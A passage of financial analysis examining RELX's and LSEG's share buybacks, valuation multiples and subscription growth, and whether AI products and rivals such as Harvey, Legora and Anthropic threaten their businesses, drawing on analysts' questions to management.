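RELX borrowed to pay for some of its share buybacks. It had just over £1.1bn of free cash flow in the first half, but spent £1.75bn on buybacks and £851m on dividends. The buybacks gave each remaining share a claim on a larger part of the company, but net debt rose to £8.7bn at the end of June, from £7.4bn a year earlier.

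The buyback's effect on RELX's share price is harder to isolate. As with LSEG's buyback, the remaining shareholders gain only if the company buys its shares cheaply, which RELX did. It bought 86.8 million shares between 2 January and 20 November, at an average of no more than 2,592p if it kept to its £2.25bn plan for the year.

At 3,000p, roughly the November price, those shares would be worth £2.6bn. The other shareholders therefore gained at least £350m, or about 20p for each of the 1,739 million shares left:

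(£2,604m − £2,250m) ÷ 1,739m = 20p

RELX had spent £1.85bn on buying back its shares by late July. If it had spent nothing more, the gain would be about 43p a share. The share price rose by about 415p between 2 February and the week in November, so buying back shares at low prices explains only 5% to 10% of the increase.

Buying shares can also push up the price by adding to demand. But RELX bought an average of 137,000 shares a day in that November week, about a third of what it bought on 4 February. The price was much higher in November, so other buyers must have been willing to pay it.

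Earnings growth explains little of the recovery either. RELX earned an adjusted 128.5p a share in 2025 and 133.6p in the twelve months to June 2026, an increase of only 4% even with the benefit of the buybacks. The shares rose 36% from their close on 3 February to 3,000p. On those earnings figures, the price-earnings multiple rose from about 17 to 22.5, so most of the recovery was a reversal of the earlier fall in the multiple. Investors had become more confident about later years, or at least less afraid of them, but the multiple was still far below its early 2025 level of 33.

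LSEG bought back £2.6bn of shares between January and late October. In November it had about 479 million shares, 5.6% fewer than in early February, so its market value rose by only 10% to 13% over those months while its share price rose by 16% to 20%. It has agreed to buy Octus, which supplies information on private credit, for about $3.5bn, and the bond-trading company Trumid for about $1.75bn. In 2027 it expects to be able to spend less on buybacks, £1.0bn to £1.5bn, so earnings per share will depend more on whether its businesses grow.

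### Why nine months can't settle the question

Subscription revenue responds slowly to customers' decisions. Subscriptions make up 85% of revenue in RELX's legal division and 78% in its scientific division, and many of the legal contracts last several years. For this reason, Engstrom told analysts to expect improvements in growth to appear gradually, and the same would be true of a decline.

Suppose all of a publisher's customers have three-year contracts, with the same number ending each month, and one customer in ten leaves when its contract ends. After nine months, a quarter of the contracts have ended and 2.5% of customers have gone. Because they left gradually, the publisher's revenue for the nine months is only about 1.25% lower than if they had all stayed. After three years, it has lost 10% of its customers.

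A publisher in this position could still report 10% growth, as RELX's legal division did, if its growth would otherwise have been 11.4%. There is no evidence that RELX was losing customers at this rate, and the company described renewals as strong, but revenue growth alone can't rule it out.

Customers upgrading to AI products may also be raising growth only temporarily. LexisNexis customers usually pay more when they upgrade, but each customer can make the same upgrade only once. If an upgrade raises spending by 12% and a quarter of customers upgrade each year, it adds three percentage points to annual growth for four years. After that, growth loses those three points unless the publisher has something else to sell them.

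Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs raised this in July, saying he had thought the upgrade brought a one-off benefit. Engstrom replied that the upgrade was a starting point, like the move from printed books to online databases, which later allowed RELX to sell analytics. When pressed for an example, Luff named Lex Machina, which analyses past cases to help lawyers decide whether to take on a new one. He didn't give a price for it or say how many customers were paying extra.

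The slowdown in growth that investors came to expect in February may also be too small to see in annual results. In the earlier valuation example, a drop of only 0.65 percentage points in expected growth was enough to cause a 14% fall in value. RELX reports underlying growth in whole percentages, so a slowdown of that size might not change the published figure.

Results also reflect events unrelated to whether customers prefer AI. Will Packer of BNP Paribas told RELX's managers that a US government proposal would stop researchers from using federal grants to pay for journal subscriptions and publication fees. He thought it had a real chance of taking effect in 2027. If it slowed the scientific division, outsiders could easily blame AI. Luff expected RELX to adapt by offering researchers a choice of journals that met their funders' rules.

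An error in the other direction is also possible. Christophe Cherblanc of Bernstein asked about a legal settlement between Anthropic and publishers, which he thought could be worth almost 1% of RELX's scientific revenue. Luff wouldn't discuss the case but said RELX would count any payment from it as a reduction in costs. The payment would therefore raise profit even if RELX gained no customers.

### What analysts were still worried about

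RELX's good results did not end questions about new competitors. Packer noted that the legal AI start-ups Harvey and Legora together had annualised revenue of more than $400m, which they had built from nothing in a few years. RELX's legal division is far larger, with revenue of £1.8bn in 2025, but 10% growth adds only about £180m (roughly $240m) a year.

Engstrom argued that RELX and companies such as Harvey and Legora were mostly competing in different markets. He put the US market for legal information, where RELX operates, at about $5bn, and the market for legal software at about $25bn. Many people expect the software market to reach $75bn to $100bn within ten years, and he said RELX would not try to lead it. If he is right, Harvey and Legora can grow quickly without taking LexisNexis's customers, but most of the new spending on legal AI would go to companies other than RELX.

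Steve Liechti of Deutsche Numis asked about Claude for Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. Engstrom called such products "not a competition at all". He said they mostly help scientists do research, often in drug development, whereas LeapSpace helps them find and compare published work. That distinction may not last, since a researcher could want one assistant for both.

By the autumn, analysts were more optimistic than share prices implied. On 22 October, Morningstar's *RELX PLC ADR Analysis* called RELX shares "deeply undervalued". In late November, Morningstar's *Experian PLC Analysis* predicted that demand for credit bureau data would hold up despite AI. RELX shares were still at least 14% below the 3,600p target that UBS had set in February.

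Koopman wrote that the longer-term threat from AI rivals had "yet to be tested". In February, UBS wanted evidence that LSEG could benefit from AI, and that evidence is still incomplete. Most of LSEG's largest customers now use its AI products, but its data division is growing only 0.2 percentage points faster than in 2025.
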